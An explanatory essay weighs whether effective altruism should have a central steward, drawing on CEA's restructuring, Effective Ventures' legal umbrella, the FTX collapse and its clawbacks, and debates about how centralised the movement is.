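# Should Effective Altruism Have a Central Stewarding Organization?

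## Effective altruism, its central organizations and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding out how to do the most good with one's money and time, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of people who pursue this project, which took shape about 15 years ago, much of it in Oxford. Its members compare causes that most donors never weigh against one another, such as malaria in poor countries, the suffering of farmed animals and the danger that advanced AI slips out of human control. Some members pledge a tenth of their income, and others choose a career by the good they expect to do in it. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA),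 said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for years.

CEA is nonetheless the nearest thing the movement has to a center. It runs the EA Global conferences and supports smaller regional ones, builds and moderates the EA Forum (the website where members publish research, announce projects and argue), and supports hundreds of student and city groups. CEA's *What is CEA?* also lists online courses, work with journalists, the introductory website effectivealtruism.org and a newsletter. The newsletter has tens of thousands of subscribers, according to Giving What We Can's donor profile *Centre for Effective Altruism*. CEA also pools and distributes donations through EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds that left CEA in 2020 and returned in 2025. It manages an office building in Oxford where about fifty people from other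 organizations work alongside its own staff. It has a community health team, whose job includes hearing reports of misconduct. CEA's *Meet the team* names four people whom anyone can contact about a problem in the community, through a form that is anonymous by default.

These services took 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and $21.8 million in operating costs that year, excluding grants, according to Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, and Oscar, its chief of staff at the time. CEA does change what it offers. In 2026 it was restructuring its grants to local groups and had stopped most of the other help that came with them. Grantees took over their own coordination calls, CEA ended its regular check-ins, and people outside CEA began organizing a successor to the yearly retreat, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*. CEA expected to settle the long-term structure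 by early 2027.

### Two bodies with one name

In the arguments of 2022 and 2023, "CEA" could mean either an umbrella charity or an organization inside it. The blog post *CEA Disambiguation* (jefftk, 2022) traces the confusion to 2011, when two young Oxford organizations wanted to incorporate. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gave careers advice. They set up an umbrella charity to hold them both and called it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also gave the movement its name. Over the following years the charity took on conferences, local groups, the Forum and community health work. The people doing that work came to form their own organization within the charity, which was also called CEA. "CEA runs EA Global" therefore referred to the inner organization, while "80,000 Hours is part of CEA" referred to the umbrella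 charity.

In September 2022 the umbrella organization renamed itself Effective Ventures and left the name "CEA" to the community organization, which was what most people already used it to mean. It announced the change in a post that was mostly about its operations team. jefftk thought the post left unclear what was changing, and three months later many people still did not know which name to use. From here on, "CEA" means the community organization.

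The confusion had a legal root that a new name could not remove. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that acted as fiscal sponsors. A fiscal sponsor lends its legal existence to projects that have none of their own: it takes in their donations, employs their staff and signs their contracts. A project such as CEA could have its own brand, budget and director and still not exist as far as a court or a bank was concerned. Grants show this plainly. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* records $3,543,240 for CEA's work, paid to Effective Ventures' American charity. (Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

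The same confusion arose over property. Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, with Open Philanthropy's money in 2022 and has since sold it for under £6 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity*. A critic who complained that "CEA" had bought a manor house was right if they meant Effective Ventures, which used to have that name, but the people who ran the conferences had not bought it.

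Even regular users of the EA Forum had not realized how the organizations were connected. *Bad omens in current EA governance* described it as "very strange" to learn that 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and CEA were not independent of one another, and that a single board could influence them all. The post contained errors, which its writer later corrected, but its central observation was accurate. The table lists the main roles in late 2022; the sums for CEA come from the EA Forum's entry on the organization, *Centre for Effective Altruism*.

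| Organization | Role in late 2022 | What it housed, funded or ran |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (UK and US charities) | Legal host | CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds, Longview Philanthropy and smaller projects |
| Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) | Funder | Over $34.7 million to CEA by August 2022 |
| Future Fund (FTX's grantmaking arm) | Funder | Nearly $14 million to CEA by August 2022 |
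| EA Funds | Project and funder | Pooled donations and made grants, including over $450,000 to CEA by August 2022 |
| CEA | Project | EA Global, the EA Forum, support for local groups, community health |
| 80,000 Hours | Project | Careers advice, a podcast, a job board |
| Giving What We Can | Project | The pledge to give a share of one's income |

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the public face of effective altruism. He was a young billionaire who said he had made his fortune in order to give it away. His Future Fund began making grants in 2022 and within months was among the movement's largest donors. That November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Roughly $8 billion of their money was missing, much of it gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm.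 FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and organizations that had planned around its promised grants lost that income. Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can reclaim past payments for creditors. Effective Ventures eventually returned $26.8 million, all that it had received. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Members of the movement wanted to know who had vetted him before he came to represent them, and who would be held accountable.

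It was hard to say whom they should ask, because neither of the two charities had a chief executive until the crisis. According to Effective Ventures' *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF*, the heads of CEA, 80,000 Hours and the other projects reported directly to the boards. The British charity appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, and the American one then appointed Robinson, who had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Many outsiders took William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, for the movement's leader. He had sat on the British board from its beginning, but he was in no position to take charge. He had advised the Future Fund, and after the collapse he stayed out of much of the board's business. When he resigned, Effective Ventures explained that he had remained a trustee for months longer than he had planned because finding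 replacements was slow.

An outside investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* reports that finding and adds that the organization made mistakes that hurt the community, though some project leaders still thought joining it had been a good choice. The Mintz finding is important, but it doesn't rule out a failure of oversight, which can happen without anyone knowing of a crime. The movement had never agreed whose job it was to vet a donor on everyone's behalf.

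### CEA's legal position since the collapse

Effective Ventures responded by giving up its role as an umbrella organization. In November 2023, the British charity's trustees decided to spin out every project into its own legal entity and take on no new ones (Effective Ventures, 2025, annual accounts). Zach announced the plan to the movement in *EV updates*. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours (2025) have both completed their spin-outs.

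The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the largest project in Effective Ventures and the slowest to leave. In January 2024 it expected the process to take 12 to 24 months, since it had to create legal entities, hire an operations team and sort out visas and intellectual property. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* then set 1 July 2025 as the date on which the two projects would leave together. They merged that day but stayed in Effective Ventures. In February 2026 CEA was the last project left there and hoped to be out by the middle of the year. A reader on the Forum asked why it should bother to leave an umbrella organization that no longer covered any other project. The reply was that the structure suited a different purpose and required two chief executives, one in each country, while an independent CEA would need only one.

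CEA now appears to have left Effective Ventures. In April 2026 the footer of CEA's website still described it as an Effective Ventures project. By November the footer instead named an American public charity, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., and two British companies limited by guarantee, which have guarantors instead of shareholders. One member of staff lists the "CEA spin-out" among past jobs. This evidence doesn't show exactly when CEA left, and CEA does not seem to have announced its departure as the other projects did, but it would be odd for CEA to describe itself this way if it were still part of Effective Ventures. CEA also has its own three-member board: Stien van der Ploeg, who chairs it and directs Animal Charity Evaluators; Jacob Eliosoff, a programmer who has worked in finance; and Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, a co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project.

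Effective Ventures has outlived its purpose, but its British charity was still registered in August 2026, with three trustees and a chief executive who used to lead CEA's work with local groups. The trustees once expected to wind it down "in 2025 or beyond" and now say 2026 or beyond.

### What a steward is, and four views of whether to have one

It is therefore much simpler to say who is in charge of CEA than it was in 2022, but who is in charge of the movement is still an open question. CEA proposes to act as the movement's steward. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 describes stewardship as taking more responsibility for whether effective altruism lives up to its potential. CEA would play a leading part in "setting and steering towards common goals", provide services that benefit everyone, and help separate organizations coordinate.

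A steward in this sense has the powers of a host, not those of an owner or a government. CEA can turn down an application to attend EA Global, ban a user from the Forum or decline a grant, and any of these may matter a good deal to a young person hoping to find work in the field. It owns its conferences and websites, but it does not own 80,000 Hours or a student group in Manila and cannot sell or close them. It also cannot tax members, tell Coefficient Giving where to send its money, or expel anyone from a movement that people join by deciding that they belong to it. The definition is still ambiguous, because helping others coordinate is different from setting their goals. AFP's reporter wrote that CEA supports the movement without directing it, but it is hard to set common goals and steer toward them without some directing.

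CEA's case for a stronger steward starts from problems that no particular organization is responsible for. Every organization in effective altruism benefits from the movement's good reputation and suffers when it is damaged, but none has much reason to spend its own money repairing it. Dependence on one large funder is a similar problem. Zach and Oscar wrote that after FTX the movement risked a downward spiral that might have ended it, and on that view somebody had to take on these shared problems.

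Others would like CEA only to provide services. It would keep running the conferences, the Forum and the courses, and drop any claim to lead. People could then judge it by the quality of its services, without first agreeing on where the movement should go. But running these services involves picking speakers and deciding which groups to fund, and those choices shape the movement whether or not CEA calls them leadership.

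A third proposal is to make the center a membership association, in which people enroll, usually pay a fee, and elect the board at a yearly general assembly. That would give the center the standing to speak for others that CEA lacks, but someone would first have to decide who counts as a member. A membership roll also fits awkwardly with how some participants see effective altruism. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit and spoke to AFP at EA Global in October 2026, called it a movement based on values and not on identity. The previous two proposals concern how much a center should do, while this one concerns whom it answers to. An elected body might direct the movement closely or do little beyond booking conference halls, so an argument for elections is not by itself an argument for a weaker or a stronger center.

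The last view is that there should be no center. CEA's functions would pass to separate organizations, and the movement would run as a do-ocracy, in which whoever takes on a task decides how to do it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, partly agrees. He told AFP that it is good for the movement to have no leader or spokesperson, even though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". That is far short of wanting to abolish CEA, and anyone who does want to abolish it has to address the drawback he names.

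## How centralized the movement is

Whether the movement needs a stronger or weaker center depends partly on how centralized it already is, and in 2023 its members disagreed about that too. William MacAskill tried to clarify the facts in a Forum post, *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023). He began by distinguishing several dimensions of centralization, since a group can be highly centralized on one and not on another. For instance, a single organization runs the Burning Man festival, but the festival's culture is meant to be close to anarchic. The table gives his five dimensions and his rating of the movement on each.

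| Dimension | The question it asks | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far does a small group determine what the whole movement does, and does that group control the money? | In the middle |
| Ownership | Does anyone legally own the things that make up the movement, such as its name? | Very decentralized |
| Group membership | How hard is it to join or leave, and how tight is the definition of a member? | Fairly decentralized |
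| Information flow | Does information only pass down from decision-makers, or also up to them and sideways between other members? | Fairly decentralized |
| Culture | Do people feel free to think and act for themselves, or do they feel they ought to defer to high-status people or to the majority? | In the middle |

The ratings for ownership and membership are straightforward, since nobody holds a trademark on "effective altruism" and anyone can claim to be part of it. The rating for information flow is less clear. MacAskill wrote the post partly because so many members did not understand how decisions were made, which suggests that people can share information freely and still not learn what they most want to know.

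He added culture to his list late, but it seemed more important to him the longer he thought about it. The movement prizes independent thought and tolerates contrarians, but its members are also unusually scrupulous, and some worry that departing from what the group is doing makes them a "bad EA". He thought harsh criticism online made this worse, because people who expect an attack are less likely to try anything unusual.

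On decision-making power, MacAskill distinguished three reasons why one person might do what another wants. Authority means the other person can punish a refusal, as a boss can. Deference means trusting the other person's judgment without necessarily knowing the reasons for it, and persuasion means hearing the reasons and finding them convincing. MacAskill rarely saw anyone in the movement give orders that others simply obeyed. Deference was more common. People quite often chose a field because they believed better-informed people thought it important. He wanted less of this, though he accepted that nobody can work everything out alone.

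He also placed the movement on a scale of centralization from North Korea to the American startup scene, with companies, the Scouts and the scientific community in between. He judged it about as centralized as Protestantism, Buddhism and many social movements, but called the exercise highly subjective.

### The evidence for and against a center

MacAskill gave evidence both that the movement was centralized and that it was not. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, supplied about 70% of the money for movement-building, and any such project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Effective Ventures housed most of the work. He listed 17 "senior figures", himself included, all of whom had held a position at Coefficient Giving or a senior one at Effective Ventures. They talked to one another fairly regularly, and many senior people usually met once a year at an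 invitation-only gathering.

However, the movement had no chief executive or leadership team. Even inside Effective Ventures, two boards, two chief executives and the head of each project shared the decisions, and the projects wrote their own strategies. Some sizable organizations, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, had never belonged to Effective Ventures. CEA said at the time that it did not control the community and did not want to.

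MacAskill also pointed to open competition. Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was serving some student groups badly, so they set up the Global Challenges Project to serve them better. The founders of Probably Good, a careers service, thought 80,000 Hours had important gaps. Neither project needed permission, and 80,000 Hours encouraged its rival. But both received money from Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder, so they are good evidence that the funder tolerates competition but weaker evidence that a project could compete without its approval.

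### The funding share since 2023

Much of the argument depends on the 70% figure. MacAskill took it from a chart of known funding between 2012 and 2023 and subtracted the Future Fund, which no longer existed, so the figure is an average over that whole period. The chart also missed a good deal of private money. One donor commented that his own gifts were more than three times the total it showed for all "other donors", but a revised version that included more private giving lowered the main funder's share by only about three percentage points.

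CEARCH, a research organization that also advises donors, got almost the same result when it counted "meta" funding from 2021 to 2023, again excluding FTX. Meta work includes movement-building as well as research into which charities are best, fundraising for them, and help with careers. Coefficient Giving provided $299 million of roughly $419 million, or 71%. That share understates the dependence on Coefficient Giving, because the next two largest funders, GiveWell and EA Funds, also received money from it.

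Nobody seems to have published the equivalent share for 2025 or 2026, and it would be hard to work out. For example, the first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that the movement's grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, but its writer withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for missing funders. One reader thought that Coefficient Giving's public database might omit up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

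The most relevant current figures cover effective giving as a whole. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that a network of more than 70 organizations directed about $2 billion to high-impact charities in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounted for about half, slightly less than its share in 2024. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) found that funding had already diversified somewhat in 2024 because of two other funders, Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund. But about half of the $2 billion went to global health, and a funder's share of that money is weak evidence of its influence over conferences and student groups.

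Moore still names Coefficient Giving as the largest single funder of organizations that support the movement. Its budget for careers and effective giving work rose from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026, so its share of the funding for that work may well be growing. It would like other donors to contribute too. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* lists new co-donors among the benefits of its first open call for effective giving projects, which drew about 40 applications and led to 11 grants.

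The source of the movement's money has changed more than the people who decide where it goes. Coefficient Giving used to rely almost entirely on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it more than doubled the amount it directed for other donors, and according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its new name reflects this shift. So the movement is a little less dependent on one couple's continued support. But an applicant whom Coefficient Giving's staff turn down is not obviously better off, because the same staff now advise more of the donors.

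The legal structure, by contrast, is far less centralized than it was. In 2023 MacAskill guessed that about half of the projects in Effective Ventures would leave within a year or two, and the charity later decided that all of them should. The main funder still played a part. Longterm Wiki's *Spinout Costs* page summarizes a record, dated May 2024, of its grant for CEA's costs of leaving. EA Funds, however, has rejoined CEA.

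### Do-ocracy, and who is responsible

MacAskill thought "do-ocracy" best described how the movement made decisions with nobody in charge. Someone with a plan asks a variety of people what they think, revises the plan and goes ahead. Someone with an idea but no time for it looks for somebody else to take it on. The one condition is consideration for others, which in this movement includes not going ahead with a project that most informed people think harmful.

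In a company, the chief executive is ultimately responsible for mistakes, but in a do-ocracy there may be nobody formally responsible for them, or for making sure that someone is. That fits what happened with FTX, where no one was responsible for vetting a donor for the whole movement. It also means that when someone writes on the Forum that "EA should do something about this", they aren't addressing anyone in particular. MacAskill added that newcomers often assume wiser people must have considered an obvious gap and left it open for a reason, when usually nobody has tried to fill it.

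He was nervous about publishing this part because he expected readers to take it as leaders disowning responsibility. His simplest explanation for the misunderstanding was that the movement grew quickly in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept people from meeting. New members could not learn how things worked through conversation, so they naturally guessed that the movement was run like a company.

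His other explanation distinguishes kinds of responsibility, which he illustrated with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A lifeguard has formal responsibility for the child, and so does anyone who wades in and says they have it covered, because both have signed up to the task. Someone who wades in to help without promising anything has interaction responsibility, which comes just from getting involved. A bystander who could help has negative responsibility, even if a lifeguard is looking on. A helper has blocking responsibility if their efforts keep away others who would have come to the rescue.

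MacAskill thought that people at the movement's core take formal and negative responsibility very seriously: they keep their promises, and they see little moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. They don't think getting involved in a problem creates a special duty, since everyone else could have helped too. Much of the outside world disagrees and holds people who step in to a higher standard than those who only watch. So when a staff member takes on a neglected job and does it passably, a critic asks why they aren't doing it better. The staff member feels punished for volunteering, while the critic believes they are holding a powerful person to account.

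This explains the mutual irritation well, but it does not show that the volunteers are right. The critics have a good case under blocking responsibility, which MacAskill himself considers close to formal responsibility. Someone who wanted to start a rival to EA Global would probably have to ask CEA's existing funder for money and persuade people to attend a second conference when their colleagues are all at the first. CEA never forbade anyone to try, but its presence makes an attempt much less likely. CEA has also changed its position since 2023, and by calling itself the movement's steward it has gone some way toward saying that it is already doing the job.

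### Plant's challenge

Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, accepted nearly all of these facts but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that one organization supplied 70% of the money, another controlled the central structures, and all the senior figures in a movement of perhaps 10,000 people came from those two organizations. On a scale where 10 means that one person holds all the power, he gave the movement an 8 and environmentalism and feminism a 2 or 3, though he admitted that he might not know enough about those two. In his view, the lack of a single legal entity showed only that the movement was not *completely* centralized, because a small group controlled it in practice, even if not in law. He added that if this group holds a private "Leaders' Forum", outsiders can reasonably conclude that its guests are the leaders. Plant wanted to make CEA a membership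 organization.

Another reader replied that Plant was treating money as the only thing that counts. Coefficient Giving could in theory threaten to stop funding any organization whose choices it disliked, and so effectively make every decision, but it does not do this. Dozens of organizations set their own plans, and most decisions never reach the funder. On this view, the movement is decentralized but has one dominant donor, which fortunately does not use its funding to control other organizations.

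The reply is right about who makes the decisions, and it shows that the movement is not a company with a hidden boss. It accounts less well for power, because a funder can shape what people do without giving orders. According to a co-director of EA Netherlands, most national groups got nearly all their money from CEA, which got nearly all of its own from a Coefficient Giving program concerned with the long-term future. The national groups therefore had a reason to promote that cause over global health or animal welfare, whether or not their members wanted them to. People disagree about how CEA's funding affects local groups. One commenter wrote that every local organizer they spoke to found CEA controlling, while a former organizer at a Norwegian university recalled virtually no conditions on the money.

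A commenter raised a related objection, that if one dimension is highly centralized, decentralization on the other four may not make up for it. If academic philosophers lived on short-term grants and one grantmaker awarded 70% of them, philosophy would still have no membership test and no owner, but it would be a very different field. MacAskill answered that he had never meant to average the five ratings and agreed that decision-making power mattered most. He added that the dimensions affect one another, since it is harder to control people if you cannot expel them and do not own the name. The commenter still rated the movement as more centralized than MacAskill had, somewhere between the Scouts and a national sports federation. A hundred Baptists who dislike their denomination can start a church and do nearly everything that other Baptists do, but it is much harder to practice effective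 altruism on any scale without the main funder or the organizations that depend on it.

Plant's conclusion about centralization seems right about funding but overstated about everything else. Evidence since 2023 has strengthened that reading, because the movement still has a dominant funder but no longer has a legal umbrella organization.

### Can a movement without leaders hide them?

The women's liberation movement had this argument half a century earlier, when many of its groups refused on principle to have leaders or formal rules. Jo Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that any group that meets for long will develop a structure, and its members can only choose whether to make it explicit. If they don't, power falls to an informal elite, usually a circle of friends who would consult one another anyway. Freeman objected that the group had never given these friends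 power and so could not take it away, though she did not think such circles were conspiracies, or even always harmful.

As a practical test, she suggested finding out whom people think it important to check with before they decide something. By that test, effective altruism clearly has an informal elite. The do-ocracy depends on people checking with others, and MacAskill could name 17 senior figures, though he conceded that it was vague who counted as one.

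Freeman's account of the "star system" fits even better. Journalists want someone to speak for a movement, and if the movement won't choose a spokesperson, journalists choose one themselves. Other members then resent the star, whom they never picked and cannot dismiss. Something close to this happened to MacAskill. He never saw himself as the face of effective altruism, but after the publicity for his 2022 book he found that many people did. He decided to give fewer prominent talks and to help other public figures emerge. Freeman's argument implies that this would spread the problem among more people without solving it, since the movement would not have chosen them either.

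In other respects the comparison is loose. Freeman was writing about small discussion groups where joining the elite could require being married, wearing the right clothes or having enough free time. Most senior people in effective altruism have job titles, boards above them and published accounts. But the movement has no formal structure *between* its organizations. Freeman wrote that when a movement as a whole has no way to set priorities, the structured organizations within it set them according to their own. This describes Coefficient Giving and CEA rather well. She also predicted that a movement that keeps power as diffuse as possible will be ineffective, but it is hard to call effective altruism ineffective when its main funder directed over $1 billion last year.

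Cathy Levine, who belonged to the same movement as Freeman, granted in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that Freeman wrote in good faith, but called her essay destructive and defended small leaderless groups. Freeman expected informal influence to survive formal rules, but thought the rules would keep it from being the only kind and give people outside the circle a way to challenge it. She wanted groups to delegate specific tasks democratically, rotate them, share information widely and hold people answerable to those who had selected them. MacAskill's proposals overlap with hers on information and on spreading authority but contain nothing on selection, so members would know more about who held power without gaining any say in it.

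### "The worst of both worlds"

MacAskill concluded that the movement had "the worst of both worlds". Many people saw it as a single body, so each part suffered for the others' mistakes, and members left gaps unfilled because they assumed someone central was handling them. Yet it lacked the close coordination of a real single body. One commenter wondered whether it might equally have the best of both, since organizations shared research and advice like colleagues and anyone could still start a project without red tape. Even if that is right, it does not excuse the misleading appearance of centralization, in which MacAskill could see no benefit. Correcting that impression would take clearer statements of who is responsible for what, and perhaps a new name for CEA.

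He leaned toward decentralizing further. He thought the strongest arguments against this were the need to deal with people who harm the whole movement and the fact that it is easier to decentralize later than to centralize later. In favor of it, he cited the benefits of competition and the risk that the movement would become fixed on its founders' opinions. His main reason was that further centralization probably would not work. A central body cannot expel anyone, so people who disliked its plan could carry on and call what they did effective altruism. A commenter who doubted this came up with 17 steps toward centralization in five minutes, most of them quite feasible, but chose not to publish the list for fear that someone might use it.

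MacAskill's preferred model was an academic field such as analytic philosophy. Philosophers have journals, a job board, an encyclopedia and an influential ranking of graduate programs, most of them created by people who noticed a gap and filled it. The American Philosophical Association runs large conferences but has little power over anyone. But Plant pointed out that the association also doesn't control the field's money, and he believed that its members elect its leaders. MacAskill held his view loosely, and wrote that if a new head of CEA wanted to lead and could win the legitimacy to do so, he would be interested to see them experiment with centralization in some areas. CEA has since begun to try this under Robinson.

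## How one failure can spread to many projects

Centralization can make projects with little in common fail together because they all depend on the same organization, funder, person or even name. Such a shared dependency is a single point of failure. The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism through all four kinds. The damage through Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization, is the best documented because a bankruptcy court and a charity regulator were both involved.

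### A shared legal entity

FTX intended much of the $26.8 million it gave Effective Ventures in 2022 for particular projects. In *Habryka's quick takes*, a Forum thread by Oliver Habryka, a reader of the court filings wrote that most of the share given to Effective Ventures' American charity was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Giving What We Can and one of the EA Funds were each meant to get about $750,000. Legally, though, the money belonged to Effective Ventures' two charities.

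After FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the estate could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing. It could also try to recover older payments, going back two years or more, if they had unfairly put money out of creditors' reach. A recipient can lose the money without having done anything wrong. A shop that sold desks to FTX could argue that FTX got desks in return, but a charity's work added nothing to the estate.

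The estate's claims were against the charities that held all the projects' money, so even a project that had never applied for an FTX grant was exposed. Donations that the donor has restricted to one project can have some protection if the accounts keep them separate. But Effective Ventures' financial controls were poor. According to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, some projects spent money in 2022 that FTX had promised but not yet sent, so they were actually spending general funds that nobody had allotted to them. Effective Ventures had no clear procedure for what to do if a project ran out of money.

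The British charity reported the bankruptcy to its regulator on 19 November. At the time, the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees set this money aside and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence allows people to deal with property they suspect is criminal without committing an offence. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month after the charity's report.

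Settling with the estate took another year. In November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a deal in which the American charity would return more than $22.5 million, according to Cameron's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023). The British charity paid back $4,246,503. The two charities returned everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, which would probably have been harder to recover.

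Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American settlement. Effective Ventures did not name a donor, but it said that all the money had either come from FTX or gone to the settlement with the original donor's support. No project had to contribute, and the charities did not use gifts that other donors had made to particular projects. The legal claim threatened every project, but outside help kept the loss out of their budgets. That good outcome depended on a donor's willingness to help. Without it, about a dozen projects might have had to argue over who should pay.

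The Charity Commission reported in May 2024 that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money. But it also found that nobody had given trustees or staff formal training on conflicts of interest, and that new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them or regularly review them as its income grew. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing and quoted the Commission's conclusion that it had tried to correct the weaknesses in its governance "at the earliest opportunity".

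For most of the projects, the main harms were probably lost time and limits on what they could say publicly. In November and December 2022, staff and board members throughout Effective Ventures needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, because its lawyers had strongly advised that such statements were risky. CEA might have gained from speaking openly, but a project that had little to do with the wider movement would have gained nothing and still shared the legal risk, so the rules had to suit the most cautious projects. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the lawyers advised against letting him.

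Effective Ventures relaxed the policy considerably in February 2023. Robinson, who wrote *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, thought the policy had seriously hurt the community's ability to understand what had happened and had reduced its trust in prominent people and institutions. But he was unsure whether it had been a mistake, because it might have prevented lawsuits. The law firm's investigation and related work also cost more than $750,000, and the boards, which already had too little time for each project, met twice a week for many months.

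### The warning in "Bad omens"

Some of this was foreseeable. In December 2022, long before the settlement, a Forum user called Ludwig argued in *Bad omens in current EA governance* that the umbrella structure exposed effective altruism to "unnecessary risks of contagion". He wanted to break up the umbrella into independent projects, starting with those that gave or received grants.

Ludwig also worried about conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can recommended funds run by EA Funds and Longview, which were also part of Effective Ventures. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund had granted $177,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Effective Ventures project, so he described the charity as paying itself. The website effectivealtruism.org sent readers to 80,000 Hours but did not mention its competitor Probably Good, which was outside Effective Ventures.

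A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that its recommendations came from five trusted evaluators and that its page about them disclosed its ties to both Longview and EA Funds. The charity raised the money for its own staff and set its own strategy, and Effective Ventures mainly helped it with finance, law and personnel. Its director added that the trustees had never influenced its strategy in two and a half years. He thought the real problem was that a few busy trustees had too many projects to give any of them enough attention. Another commenter pointed out that Asterisk, a magazine under Effective Ventures, had published a very critical review of a book by MacAskill, who was on the board.

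Ludwig corrected the post. He had missed the disclosure and a public commitment to report what Longview's fund spent. He withdrew the claim that the structure existed to give the board central control over the movement's strategy, and now thought its purpose was to share operations and oversight. The reply made him trust Giving What We Can "a fair bit more", but he still did not think it had enough protection from interference or legal risk.

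Replies in the discussion thread showed that the umbrella charity's trustees left its projects alone, which counts considerably against the charge of central control. But a creditor can sue the charity whether or not its board interferes with the projects. One reader asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' budget if the charity went bankrupt.

The replies argued more convincingly that leaving would be difficult. To become independent, Giving What We Can would have to set up charities in two countries, ask donors to restart their recurring gifts, and risk losing bequests from people who had named the old charity in their wills. Its director estimated that many ways of doing this would set it back by one to two years, though it did eventually leave.

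### A prominent person or a shared name

One organization's failure can harm another through the people they share, even when their finances are separate. Two of the British charity's trustees had roles at FTX's charitable arm. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that this made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the foundation. After the collapse, the other trustees excluded both men from decisions about FTX. That was proper, but it left only three of the five trustees to handle the biggest problem the board had faced.

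In February 2023 the charity reported another serious incident, unrelated to FTX. It was a safeguarding matter involving a trustee, from before that person joined the board. The trustee resigned, and Effective Ventures investigated and then rewrote its misconduct policies for every project. The review was worth doing, but a dozen projects had to go through it at once, partly because one board oversaw them all.

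The same person can also link a funder to the organizations it funds. A senior program officer at Open Philanthropy sat on the board while Open Philanthropy was paying for much of CEA's work. Some commenters on *Bad omens in current EA governance* thought this gave a large donor too much power over a charity. Others answered that major funders often have a board seat, and that a good grantmaker can use the seat to improve an organization.

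People can blame one project for another's failure because the two share a name, even if they share no money or staff. After Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a reader of jefftk's post argued that the projects were really one organization with one board, so a complaint about any of them was a complaint about all. The reader also worried that insisting on the correct new names would make it harder to connect old criticism with new. Another commenter thought critics should blame the trustee who pushed for the purchase, the trustees who agreed to it and the funder who paid for it, not CEA's managers.

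The second view is fairer to CEA's staff, but most people will never look up which charity owned the building, and they may well hold "effective altruism" responsible for all of it. Legal separation does little to protect an organization from that blame, especially one with effective altruism in its name.

### A shared funder

Separate incorporation also did little to protect organizations that had counted on FTX's money. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the loss of the Future Fund's promised grants, which affected grantees both inside and outside Effective Ventures.

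Independent organizations also gave back money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, set its grant aside and in 2024 returned it to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap, while organizations that had already spent their grants faced a harder choice. The research funder BERI returned all of its FTX money after settlement proceedings, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Both organizations still lost the money, but because they were independent, the loss did not become another charity's legal problem.

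Many other grantees had to wait until November 2024, when the estate's deadline for suing them passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand commented that the limit there might be six years, though he doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers to recover a small grant.

Gooen (2023), in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, observed that the movement's few main funders support many small organizations, a combination he thought unusual. The movement can therefore look decentralized on a list of charities and still be vulnerable to one decision by Coefficient Giving.

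### An illustrative example with ten projects

Suppose ten projects without legal separation share one entity, and its failure would stop them all. If the entity has a 5% chance of failing each year, there is a 5% chance each year that all ten stop together.

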